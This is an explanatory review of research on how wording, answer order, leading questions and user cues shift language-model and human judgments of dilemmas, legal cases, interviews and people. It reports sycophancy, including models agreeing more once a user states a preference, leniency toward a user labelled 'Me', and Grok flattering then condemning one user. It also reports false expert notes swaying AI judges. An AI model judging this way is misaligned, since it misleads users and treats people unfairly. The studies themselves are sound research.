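Some contradictions might be reasonable caution. If a judge answers yes only when it is at least 60% sure, and it considers a text 50% likely to be toxic, it will answer no both when asked whether the text is toxic and when asked whether it is non-toxic. But GPT-5's reasons are harder to defend. One reply concerned a plan to steal from a charity. GPT-5 answered no when asked whether the reply gave usable guidance, because the reply was vague. It also answered no when asked whether the reply avoided giving guidance, because the reply described a specific tactic. A cautious judge would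 have called the reply borderline both times.

These tasks have accepted right answers and don't involve judging a person, so the percentages can't be applied to judgments of the museum applicant. The models are also no longer new, as the latest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. The smallest would be a strange choice for scoring interviews. Later experiments cover newer models but use different kinds of questions.

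### A lean toward "no"

When asked for moral advice, language models often answer no to both of two opposite wordings of the same choice. 404 Media illustrated this finding with a case in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One wording asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) separated two biases that a single question would mix up, omission bias (a preference for doing nothing) and a preference for answering "no". In an invented example, a model answers "no" 90% of the time when asked whether to leave and 60% of the time when asked whether to stay. It therefore recommends staying, which is the inaction, 90% of the time on the first question and 40% on the second, for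 an average of 65%. It answers "no" 75% of the time on average. Measured from an even 50% split, the model leans 15 points toward inaction and 25 points toward "no".

Cheung and colleagues first compared models with 285 Americans and found a stronger omission bias in the models. In a second study, with 474 people, they reworded the dilemmas and found that most models were also biased toward answering "no", while people were not. They found the same in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

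Huang later reanalyzed the published data and estimated that the wording shifted people's verdicts too, by about 12 percentage points on average, but not consistently toward "no".

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar bias in English, German and Polish. The models favored "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing.

The training that turns a model into a chatbot may cause both biases. In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version had both biases, while the version without that training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. This is good evidence about Llama 3.1, but the comparison covers only that model.

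### Word, position or verdict

When a model answers "no" to a question ending with "answer yes or no", it could be favoring the word "no", the last option listed, or the verdict that "no" expresses. In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, Huang tried to separate these three possibilities using 20 moral dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials.

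Huang first changed one verb, asking a model whether it approved of an action and, in a separate session, whether it opposed the action. Each question had two versions, one ending in "yes or no" and the other in "no or yes". The invented figures below show how often a model might answer yes.

| | "yes or no" | "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | 40% | 60% |
| Do you oppose? | 30% | 50% |
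| Average | 35% | 55% |

A model that treats approving and opposing as opposites will answer "yes" half the time on average, whatever its moral view. This model answers "yes" 35% of the time when the answers are in the usual order and 55% when they are reversed, for an average of 45%. Of the 15 points missing in the usual order, five come from a bias toward "no" wherever it appears, and ten come from a bias toward whichever answer is last.

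The next test replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters "A" and "B", swapping which letter meant which and again presenting the options in both orders. If the model still favors the negative verdict whichever letter stands for it, the lean is toward the verdict itself, but if the lean disappears, the word "no" caused it.

Huang also had models rate each action on number scales that varied in wording and direction, and choose between the two actions without answering yes or no. These answers show whether a model's view of the dilemma changes or only how it reports that view.

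The July 2026 results covered five leading models on the yes-or-no questions. With the options in the usual order, "no" last, and without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "yes" about 7% of the time, where a consistent model would average 50%. Of the 43-point shortfall, roughly 27 points were associated with the word "no" itself and 16 with its position as the last option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell 16 points short, with seven associated with the word and nine with the position. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models were within about two points of 50%.

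When the models answered with letters instead of words, the tendency to give the negative verdict almost vanished in all five. Their ratings also changed little between equivalent forms, typically by 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. Huang concluded that wording had changed how the models reported their judgments but had left the judgments mostly unchanged. The letter answers were still not neutral, since Haiku's preference for the last option grew from about 20 points with words to 29 with letters.

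A revised version in November, with ten models and more than 1.3 million calls, gave less clear-cut results. GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning turned off, now had a pull of 21 points that stayed with the verdict even when letters replaced the words. Huang then rewrote the entire question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of changing only the verb. The pull shrank to between three and seven points, which could be due to chance. So the pull can come from the verdict itself after all, but it also depends on how the question is worded.

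Reasoning before answering usually helped the Claude models. In the usual order, it moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 35 points toward yes, which brought it much closer to balance. GPT-5.4 mini was already close to balance without reasoning, and a small amount of reasoning moved it about nine points toward yes.

Huang agrees with Cheung and colleagues that the answers flip but disagrees about what a flip means. Huang has the better evidence on that because the original studies didn't separate the word from its position and verdict. But the two tested different models, so Huang's results can't establish what caused the lean in GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. Llama's chatbot training could just as easily have created a bias toward a word as a bias toward moral caution. The cause makes no difference to someone who asks once and acts on the answer, but it matters more to whoever writes the scoring form, because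 a model's ratings are still usable if they stay steady when its yes-or-no answers don't.

Repeating a question in the same words doesn't reveal how sensitive a model is to wording. Models that seldom refused to answer gave the same answer to every repeat of a form 82% to 92% of the time. Yet 15% to 50% of the dilemmas had at least two equivalent forms whose usual answers were opposite. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views did not hold.

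The biases toward "no" and toward the last option were strongest in dilemmas where a model's ratings were close to the middle of the scale, which is consistent with Huang's formula for two-way choices.

### Questions that name an answer

A question can also suggest an answer by naming it, as "Is she shy?" does. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) presents a large test of this, built from 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and robotics. In one legal case, a customer wants to sue a national chain in small claims court after its local branch has closed. The correct category is "courts", and "consumer" is one of the wrong ones.

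| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Is this a courts question? | Yes |
| This is not a courts question, correct? | No |
| Is this a consumer question? | No |
| This is not a consumer question, correct? | Yes |

Each answer is tested with a plain question and a negated one, so a model that always agrees gets only half of the questions right. Kim and colleagues also wrote questions that included reasons. Some asked whether the case belonged to a category "based on" a particular fact, and others stated the fact before asking about the category. The facts were true but one-sided, as when a form mentions only the quiz night before asking whether the applicant is outgoing.

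The nine open models tested had between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters. Some had high average accuracy but got almost no cases right under every wording. This near-zero score doesn't mean that most of their answers changed with the wording. A case with yes-or-no questions has at least 54 versions, and a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right in only 6% of cases. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult cases, so average accuracy and this score are less closely related than the calculation suggests.

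Some of the questions are also less equivalent than they look. Someone suing a shop could reasonably think the case is about both courts and consumers. Asking whether it is a courts question "based on" the customer's dissatisfaction may be read as asking whether dissatisfaction is a good reason for that category, in which case "no" would be a sensible answer even though the category is right. "This is not a courts question, correct?" is ambiguous in the same way as "Is she not outgoing?", since a plain "no" in ordinary English can mean either that it is a courts question or that it isn't.

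### When the user has a view

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's view because the user holds it, even when agreeing makes the answer less accurate. A wording effect can occur without the user having a view. Asking "Is this toxic?" on one printed form and "Is this non-toxic?" on another changes the wording without revealing an opinion. The two can occur together because wording often reveals what the user thinks. A manager who writes "She's shy, right?" names a trait, expresses a belief and asks for agreement.

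Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, partly separated these using 106 models, including some of the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models gave yes-or-no advice on 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked about both options in every decision so that a model's preference for one would not affect the average. The table gives the average share of yes answers.

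| Basic question | Asked neutrally | As a statement with "right?" | As a statement with "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Willow the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Willow? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Nearly all the models agreed more often with a hesitant user than with a confident one. There may be good reason for some of that gap, since "Willow is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Willow might be better, and the same could be said of the other name.

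More surprisingly, "right?" lowered agreement on average. In the first row, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed four points more when the question used "right?" than when it was neutral, while the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less. Claude 3 Haiku agreed seven points more, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed 39 points less. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average and rose in 105 of the 106 models.

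Pure sycophancy would raise agreement in both cases, and a model that had learned to ignore users' preferences would treat both alike. The newer models do neither, and seem to have become resistant to one way of asking for agreement while still agreeing more when asked in another. Parikh can't tell whether a "no" means disagreement or a refusal to choose. The size of the "right?" effect also depends heavily on the neutral question used for comparison, and the effect is very small in the second row.

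The wording effect may come from chatbot training. Before that training, four families of open models agreed about equally often with questions ending in "right?" and "maybe?". Afterward, they agreed with "maybe?" 10 to 28 percentage points more often than with "right?". This fits what Cheung and colleagues found with Llama, although they studied a different effect.

Models can also favor a user who has expressed no opinion. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton gave models arguments between Wikipedia editors, each ending in a personal attack, and asked whose behavior was more problematic. They replaced one editor's username with "Me" in the speaker labels and the list of possible answers, and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. This test is closer to the museum's problem than the others because the models had to judge people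 from a transcript.

The table shows how often each model blamed the editor who had made the attack.

| Model judge | All usernames kept | Attacker labeled "Me" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 76% |

The person most at fault isn't necessarily the attacker, but a label can't change who that person is. When the researchers removed the attack, leaving the models only the earlier comments, Llama's drop grew from 20 points to 22 and Mistral's from three to seven. The label made little difference when the researchers asked only whether the conversation ended in a personal attack.

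When an innocent editor was called "Me", the models identified the attacker 13 points more often in two-person conversations, but no more often than usual in six-person ones. The gain mostly didn't reflect better judgment, because a model that avoids accusing "Me" in a two-person conversation has to accuse the attacker.

The label "Me" could justify a little leniency if people who submit an argument for judgment are more often the injured party. Farzi and colleagues note that narrators in a well-known collection of such stories are judged at fault less often than the others. That could justify some of the shift when the attack is missing, but it hardly justifies a 20-point drop when the model can read the attack. Three of the four models are small, and GPT-4.1 mini hardly changed, so this needs testing on current models before anyone assumes that an applicant who submits her own interview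 would get a more lenient verdict.

A plain assertion can also sway a model acting as a judge. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded but Not Immune* that a false note about an expert's verdict could overturn up to 40% of the correct verdicts that models gave on other AI agents' work, even when the judging models could check the evidence.

### Human in form or only in name

Researchers often name the biases they find in models after human biases, though the two sometimes differ. The clearest mismatch is in acquiescence, since people tend to say yes and many of these models lean toward "no". The Claude models in Huang's tests also favored the last option, while people filling in written surveys tend to favor the first. The Llama models in Hwang and colleagues' study did lean toward yes, but the questions used can't separate a tendency to agree from a preference for the word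 "yes".

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that "framing" describes their experiments only loosely. The classic experiments on people describe the same outcome as a gain or a loss, while theirs ask a question and its negation. The closest parallel in human research is the custody problem, where choosing which of two parents to award custody is equivalent to choosing which to deny it. Shafir proposed that people look for strengths when they award custody and weaknesses when they deny it. A model that did the same would look for usable guidance when asked whether a reply gave any, and for vagueness when asked whether the reply avoided giving it, so it would answer yes to both questions.

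GPT-5 answered yes to both questions about a reply on a video game that glorified war, calling it specific under one and vague under the other. But it answered no to both questions about the charity, and most of its contradictions were of this second kind. By a rough calculation from the published figures, GPT-5 answered no twice in 3.7% of pairs and yes twice in 1.0%. Llama 3.3 70B answered no twice in 1.8% and yes twice in 6.6%. A search for evidence that fits the question could therefore explain most of Llama's contradictions but not most of GPT-5's.

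Leading questions are somewhere in between. The Texas students took an interviewer's question as a clue about the woman, and stopped when they learned that it had been drawn at random from a fishbowl. Models follow a user's stated preference, which looks similar. But many newer ones move away from the answer that "right?" suggests, which would be an odd way to treat a clue. Parikh didn't tell the models that a preference had been picked at random, so it is unclear whether they would stop following it, as the students did.

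The closest resemblance is between the "Me" experiment and the forensic experts who scored offenders differently depending on which side they thought had hired them. In both, the file and the question stayed the same and only the judge's apparent connection to one side changed. The experts' scores also differed less on the instrument that relied on countable facts, just as the models' answers changed less about whether an attack had occurred than about who deserved the blame. The causes may differ, since the experts had a paying client, while only a two-letter label connected the models to a side.

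## What happens when people and models judge the same material?

Only one experiment seems to have asked people and language models to judge the same person and varied the wording of the question in the same way for both. A machinist who writes as Corbinuw ran this pilot and published it in 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum. He says it was his first structured experiment. Other researchers have given people and models the same court cases or interviews, but when they reworded the request, they usually did so only for the models.

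### Ten questions and two dialogues

During long conversations with Corbinuw, Grok first placed him in the top 0.5% for erudition. When he asked for an objective evaluation, it called him ordinary, and when he asked for a critical one, it was scathing. This could have been sycophancy, since he had repeatedly pressed for verdicts, so he designed a test without that pressure.

Corbinuw took two dialogues, one philosophical and one about the workplace, and had Grok, ChatGPT and Claude judge the user in each. Every model answered ten questions per dialogue, each in a fresh session with the full dialogue, so its earlier answers could not affect later ones. Two people answered the same ten questions. He calculated eta squared, the share of the variance in a judge's scores associated with the type of question, such as neutral or flattering.

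| Model judge | Philosophical dialogue | Workplace dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 93% | 92% |
| ChatGPT | 85% | 71% |
| Claude | 81% | 95% |

The shares were 33% and 56% for the two people. Corbinuw concludes that the models either have no stable opinion of the user or cannot reliably use the one they have, and that they produce a new opinion to suit each request.

Six other people had already answered an earlier version on paper, with five questions about the workplace dialogue. Their scores also changed with the wording. One gave a lower score under the flattering question than under the neutral one, and another gave a score five points higher. On a simpler measure of spread, the six averaged 1.04, close to the figure for some models. Corbinuw's explanation is that people lean in different directions while models all follow the prompt. If he is right, an employer could cancel out much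 of the effect by averaging the scores of several recruiters, but not those of several models. However, five answers per person are too few to distinguish a personal tendency from a mistake.

He also tried to give the models a fixed opinion. Each model wrote a summary of its conclusion about the user, then answered the ten questions from that summary alone.

| Model judge | With the workplace dialogue | With its own summary |
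|---|---|---|
| Grok | 92% | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 71% | 85% |
| Claude | 95% | 63% |

Claude's share fell a good deal and Grok's fell a little, but ChatGPT's rose. If the models had only been forming a new opinion each time, a written opinion should have steadied all three. With one run per model, it is hard to know whether the differences between them would recur.

### Is the comparison fair?

Two people can't represent people in general, especially when their shares are 22 points apart. Corbinuw doesn't say whether each of them saw all ten questions together. If they did, they could have stayed close to their first score, as many of Lambdin and Shaffer's students seem to have done. The models started afresh every time, so the same test would have been harder for the models.

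Some of the ten wordings were also instructions, such as to be maximally critical. A judge who followed them perfectly would have a share close to 100%, while a person who ignored them and kept giving an honest opinion would have a low one. The shares therefore partly measure how willing each judge was to follow instructions.

Corbinuw's better evidence comes from Grok's output when he asked it to be critical about the philosophical dialogue. The output included the claim that the user had "no real interest in technical details", although the user had discussed the faint radiation left over from the early universe and the formation of the first atomic nuclei. But this is one sentence from one model, and Corbinuw doesn't report how often the models or the people made such mistakes.

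The small number of answers inflates everyone's share. Even if ten scores were unrelated to question type, the types would account for an average of (k − 1)/(10 − 1) of the variance by chance, where k is the number of types. That is 22% for three types and 33% for four. So the person with a share of 33% may not have responded to question type, which supports Corbinuw's case. The models' shares are too high for chance to be a likely explanation.

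A low share doesn't prove that a person ignored the wording. She might give an eight under one flattering question and a five under another because a single word annoyed her. The wording changed her score by three points, but because both questions are of the same type, the calculation treats the difference as unexplained variation, which lowers her share.

Corbinuw compares his figures with a rule of thumb from social psychology, by which an effect is large if it accounts for more than 14% of the variance, and notes that the models' figures are five to seven times that threshold. The two kinds of figure aren't comparable. In a typical psychology experiment, differences between participants make up most of the variance. Corbinuw calculated each share from one judge's scores for one dialogue, so the variance couldn't include differences between judges or between the people being judged.

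### The same shift with different shares

The biggest problem is that a share of variance depends on how scattered a judge's scores are, as well as on how far the wording moves them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generous wording gives the museum applicant an average of seven and a stricter one gives her six, and that this is true of both a model and a recruiter. Each average is half a point from the middle, so the variance between wordings is 0.5², or 0.25, for both judges. The formula is:

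share = variance between wordings / (variance between wordings + variance within each wording)

When the wording stays the same, the model's scores vary less than the recruiter's, with a standard deviation of 0.1 compared with 0.7.

| Judge | Wording shift | Variance between wordings | Variance within each wording | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 point | 0.25 | 0.01 | 96% |
| Recruiter | 1 point | 0.25 | 0.49 | 34% |

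The wording shifts the recruiter's average and the model's by the same amount. Her share is lower only because she is less consistent, which is not an advantage. These invented shares are close to the highest and lowest in the pilot, so the pilot's shares would look much the same if wording had shifted the averages of its people and models equally.

The full scores would settle whether wording moved people less than models, but the few that Corbinuw quotes in his post don't clearly show that it did. Grok's scores for the philosophical dialogue differed by 5.5 points between the teacher's wording and the critical one. One of the six earlier human raters moved five points between the neutral and flattering wordings, which is nearly as far if everyone used the same scale. Corbinuw chose both as examples, so neither is an average.

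The same doubt applies to ChatGPT's result in the summary test. A short summary may have made its scores more alike within each question type, which would raise the share even if the gaps between types stayed the same.

### What 189 interviews do to the share

A much larger set of model ratings shows how much the share depends on the design. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 open models rate 189 interviews for depression by filling in an eight-question symptom questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, on behalf of each person. Lin used five wordings, including the questionnaire's own instruction, a request to answer as an experienced psychiatrist, and an order to treat a symptom as absent if the person hadn't mentioned it.

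| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Person interviewed | 10.5% |
| Wording | 7.7% |
| Person × wording | 0.3% |

Most of the rest came from the answer format and from interactions, such as some models responding more than others to a change of format. The parts that involve wording add up to about 21%. If Lin had used one interview, one model, one answer format and one version of the transcript, wording would have accounted for all the remaining variance, even though the models would have been no more sensitive to it. This is because Lin read the models' answer probabilities directly, which left no randomness in the scores. By a rough calculation from Lin's figures, the scores would then typically spread by about two points out of 24 across the five wordings.

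The tiny person × wording figure means that, averaged over the models, a given wording raised or lowered nearly everyone's score by a similar amount. Changing the wording would therefore mostly affect how many people a clinic flagged, not how they ranked. But the wordings gave the models different instructions, and their effects varied widely. Telling a model to answer as a psychiatrist changed a median 7% of its decisions about who screened positive, while the rule about unmentioned symptoms changed 21%. That rule is a new scoring policy, so a clinician who followed it would change her ratings too.

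Lin's models were small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the study can't show whether people would have been more consistent.

### The general's appeal

The human comparison is firmer in law, where researchers can give a model the same documents that judges read. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges decided an appeal by a senior officer convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. In one version, the officer regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation. In the other, he mocked the tribunal. The judges also received an earlier ruling that supported either upholding or reversing the conviction.

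The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the officer showed no remorse, whereas the earlier ruling made no reliable difference to their decisions. GPT-4o followed the earlier ruling and did not respond reliably to the officer's remorse. The gap was widest when the officer was sympathetic and the ruling favored conviction. In that case, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with 40% of the judges.

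Ninety-one law students had also decided the case, and their verdicts resembled GPT-4o's. Posner and Saran take this as a sign that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals, since few people would prefer students to professional judges. But the earlier ruling was only persuasive, not binding, so the judges were free to depart from it, and nobody can score either group for accuracy.

Posner and Saran then reworded the task for GPT-4o in several ways:

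- When they asked how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 17 or 18 in every version of the case.
- When they told it to consider how sympathetic the officer was, it still didn't favor him, but it stopped following the earlier ruling reliably.
- When they asked it to imagine being a subject in a social science experiment, it behaved much as it had before.
- When they asked it, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been "correct" or "incorrect", it followed the earlier ruling more closely, and the officer's character began to matter.

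The scholar's question is nearly an equivalent wording, because an appeal judge deciding a purely legal question should normally uphold a correct decision. Posner and Saran say that this question brought GPT-4o closer to the human judges. By their description, though, GPT-4o was more likely to agree with the conviction of the sympathetic officer, whereas the judges were harder on the unsympathetic one. Unless that description contains an error, the model became sensitive to the officer's character, but in the opposite direction from the judges.

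It isn't clear what caused the change, because the role and the answer words changed together. Chance may have played a part, since 24 of the 100 verdicts came out differently when Posner and Saran reran the original experiment with the same settings. They also didn't give the reworded questions to any judges, who might also have been affected by the new wording.

Newer models gave mixed results. The officer's character affected the verdict in four of the eight combinations of model and temperature in which the model read the complete documents, and in one of those four the sympathetic officer did worse. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues about the officer's character because it read summaries of the longest documents. But by their own account, those details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

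### A car accident in Kansas

The war crimes case was unusual, so Posner and Saran turned to an ordinary car accident in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges whether Kansas or Nebraska law should decide an injured passenger's damages. A court had put her pain and suffering at $750,000, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The experimenters again varied which party deserved more sympathy.

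GPT-5 reached the answer the experimenters considered legally correct in all 200 runs, while the judges reached it 52% of the time. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 reliably favored the more sympathetic party. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since only 31% applied it when 46% should have under the law. Some of their errors may be defensible, because one of the two legal tests depends on which state has the "most significant relationship" to the case, which leaves room for discretion.

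Posner and Saran report that GPT-5's results largely held up under other prompts. This is evidence that a strong model can give a consistent verdict when a task has a definite rule and all the documents needed to apply it, but a question such as "How outgoing is she?" has no such rule.

The 200 runs also differ from 200 judges because, as Posner and Saran point out about their first study, runs of one model vary only through randomness, while judges vary in experience and outlook. Asking GPT-5 again is more like asking the same judge again than asking a different one. Comparing the spread across runs with the spread across judges therefore gives little evidence of whether a single judge would be less consistent than the model.

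### A broken iPad and a Yale degree

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested whether irrelevant details about a person change a model's judgment. In one story, a student named Lucia lends a classmate her iPad, and the classmate either returns it or breaks it. People tend to see victims as more moral, and so did all five models. The models rated Lucia's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when her iPad was broken, compared with 0.5 points higher for people in earlier research.

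Liu also tested the halo effect, in which one impressive feature colors other judgments.

| What changed | Effect in people | Effect in models |
|---|---|---|
| A prestigious company discriminated against staff, not an ordinary one | 3 times the compensation | 1.6 to 3.1 times |
| A doctor embezzled money, not a receptionist | 8 months longer in prison | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
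| An expert witness came from Ohio State, not Yale | 1.5 points more likely to give a death sentence | 0.1 to 0.6 points |

Liu concludes that the halo effect is somewhat weaker in models. However, the human figures come from earlier studies, and Liu changed the details so that the models couldn't recognize the stories. The smaller effect could therefore reflect the different company or crime. Prison terms and compensation also depend on how serious each case sounds, so a difference of eight months may not mean the same thing in two different stories.

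People in the earlier research thought less of a victim of sexual assault if she had first consented to some intimacy. Liu reports that no model did, but this result is weaker than it looks because only the two ChatGPT models rated both victims. They gave both women the maximum rating of nine, so the scale could have hidden a difference in how they judged them.

Liu changed facts about the people and kept the question the same, so none of this tests question wording. The work is closer to the experiments on labels such as "patient".

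### Interviews that both have scored

In the studies closest to the museum's problem, trained people and models read the same interviews. In most of these studies, models agree with people about as much as people agree with each other, but agreement between people can be low.

In *Patterns vs. Patients*, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) asked three psychiatrists, three psychotherapists and 16 models to diagnose the people in seven life-story interviews and rate the severity of each diagnosis. Three of the interviewees had borderline personality disorder, three had narcissistic personality disorder and one was healthy. The professionals hardly agreed with one another about the diagnoses (kappa = 0.11).

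On diagnosis and severity combined, the two best models were right 65% of the time on average and the professionals 44%, but this compares the best two of 16 models with the average professional. On diagnosis alone, 12 of the 16 models were right in 57% of their attempts, equivalent to four of the seven cases, while the average professional was right in 3.6 cases. With only seven cases, one more or less would change the comparison.

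The models and the professionals made different mistakes. The models recognized 98% of the borderline cases but also gave that diagnosis to people who didn't have it, which the professionals never did. The models identified only 3.5% of the narcissistic cases, compared with 33% for the professionals, but rated the severity of those cases correctly more often than the professionals (41% against 22%). Drożdż and colleagues suspect that the models tended to avoid the word "narcissism" because it is so judgmental.

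If so, the models had detected a problem but withheld the label. Huang similarly distinguished a model's judgment of a moral dilemma from the word it uses to report that judgment. Testing this idea would require asking judges about the same interviews without using the label, but every judge in this study filled in the same form.

Other studies report better agreement, usually on narrower questions. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored people's conflict resolution and project management from conversations. Kappas between experts ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 even after several rounds of training, and a model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) compared models with human resources managers on job-interview transcripts, giving the managers a similarly formatted request. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5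 Turbo came close to the managers' average scores on qualities such as fluency, politeness and grammar, which are probably easier to judge than character.

In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), people and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the interviewer, including on the use of leading questions. The people agreed moderately with one another, and the model agreed with their median rating about as well. This is an encouraging sign that a model can notice leading questions. However, the students who heard Swann and colleagues' tapes also noticed the bias in the questions and still rated the woman in line with that bias.

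Agreement with a median can make a model look better than it is, because a median or an average of several people contains less error than one person's score. Suppose any two recruiters' scores correlate at 0.50. The correlation between one recruiter and the average of k others is:

correlation = r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

If two recruiters' ratings correlate at 0.50, a typical recruiter's ratings would correlate at 0.61 with the average of three others. A model that correlates at 0.50 with the average of three recruiters therefore does worse than a typical recruiter would, even though its score equals the correlation between two recruiters.

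Few of these studies varied the wording, even for the models. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) did vary it for models, whose ratings it compared with 2,400 human judgments of 100 interview excerpts. It used Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4's average alpha against the human median was 0.74 with the original prompts, and 0.71 and 0.67 with two rewritten versions of each. The drop is modest, and a large shift in the ratings would probably have lowered alpha further. But the prompts concerned the quality of people's answers, not the people themselves, and the study did not reword the instructions for the human raters.

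Researchers sometimes also choose the wording that brings a model's judgments closest to people's. Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, tried various prompts and settings before reporting a kappa above 0.6 for three themes in a set of audio transcripts. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but the result applies to a well-chosen prompt, and a recruiter who writes her own question may get much less agreement.

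An employer also cannot check a prompt by seeing whether several models agree. In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025), the larger models' scores agreed with one another, with intraclass correlations from 0.77 to 0.91, but that did not guarantee agreement with the human raters.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Researchers have occasionally varied the wording for both people and models in tasks other than judging people, as Cheung and colleagues did with moral dilemmas. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compared six models with students on choices worded as lives saved or lives lost, as in Lambdin and Shaffer's disease problem. Both the models and the students could open cards with more information before deciding.

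Students who opened at most one card chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often under one wording than under the other. Those who opened more cards showed no clear difference. Two of the models still showed gaps of 28 to 66 points. These gaps are in percentage points, not shares of variance, so a judge's consistency can't inflate them the way it can inflate the figures in Corbinuw's pilot.

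Wording seems to have affected those two models more than it affected the students. But the students chose how many cards to open, so the ones who read more may have been more careful to begin with. The models in the experiment also answered without reasoning first, and the paper cites work by Ge and colleagues (2026) in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to this kind of wording.

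## What would a fair comparison have to measure?

A fair comparison would give people and models the same transcripts and the same set of equivalently worded questions, then check their verdicts against evidence from outside the interview. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on judgments about people, but it would not be hard to design.

### An experiment with ten acquaintances

Suppose researchers interview 100 volunteers for half an hour each and ask ten people who know each volunteer well to tick either "outgoing" or "not outgoing". Judges read the transcripts. Half estimate how many of the ten acquaintances ticked "outgoing", and the other half estimate how many ticked "not outgoing". If seven acquaintances called a volunteer outgoing, the right answers are seven and three. Subtracting each "not outgoing" estimate from ten puts both groups' answers on the same scale, and any remaining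 gap between the two groups' averages is the wording shift.

Acquaintances can be wrong about someone, but the count gives judges a question with a right answer, in the same units as their scores. It also reduces the problem that made 9 look larger than 221, because judges don't have to decide for themselves how sociable an outgoing person must be. An employer would learn more from later job performance, but that takes longer to collect, and the researchers would need to hire people regardless of their interview scores to avoid the disputed corrections of earlier interview studies.

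The two wordings have to call for the same verdict. The researchers should also choose each judge's wording by coin toss and tell the judges, both human and model, that they did, so that none has reason to take the wording as a clue about the volunteer. A second version of the experiment could leave out this explanation, since real managers don't choose their questions by coin toss.

Human and language-model evaluators both need the full transcript, including the interviewer's questions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Otherwise, a gap between their judgments might come from differences in the format or the evidence.

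Each person answers under only one wording, so a first answer can't influence a second. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the stricter judges all end up in one group. The model should read each transcript several times under each wording, always in a fresh session, because a single run can't separate the effect of the wording from randomness. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce "wildly different results" when it repeats a task.

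A harder difference to remove is that a person who reads ten transcripts in a row can compare the volunteers with one another, while a model that reads each transcript in a fresh session can't. The researchers could look separately at the first verdict each person gave, or let the model read a series of transcripts too.

A fair comparison should also include several pairs of wordings and several models. With a single pair, a large shift in judgments might only mean that one of the questions was clumsily worded.

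### How many people and how many transcripts

The number of people depends mainly on the size of the shift the researchers want to detect. If each person gives one verdict, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, at the usual 5% significance level, when

people per wording ≈ 16 × noise² / shift²

Noise here is the standard deviation of different people's verdicts on the same target under the same wording. With a noise of one point, the formula gives these numbers:

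| Shift to detect | People per wording |
|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 16 |
| 0.6 points | 44 |
| 0.3 points | 178 |
| 0.2 points | 400 |

Detecting a shift half as large requires four times as many people. With one person per wording, the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about four points or more.

To show that a model is more sensitive to wording than people are, researchers have to detect the difference between the two shifts. They can run the model enough times to measure its shift on a given set of transcripts almost exactly, so the same formula applies with the difference in place of the shift. If the wording moves people by 0.6 points and a model by 1.2, the difference is 0.6 and about 44 people per wording are enough. If it moves the model by 0.8, the difference is only 0.2 and researchers need about 400 people per wording.

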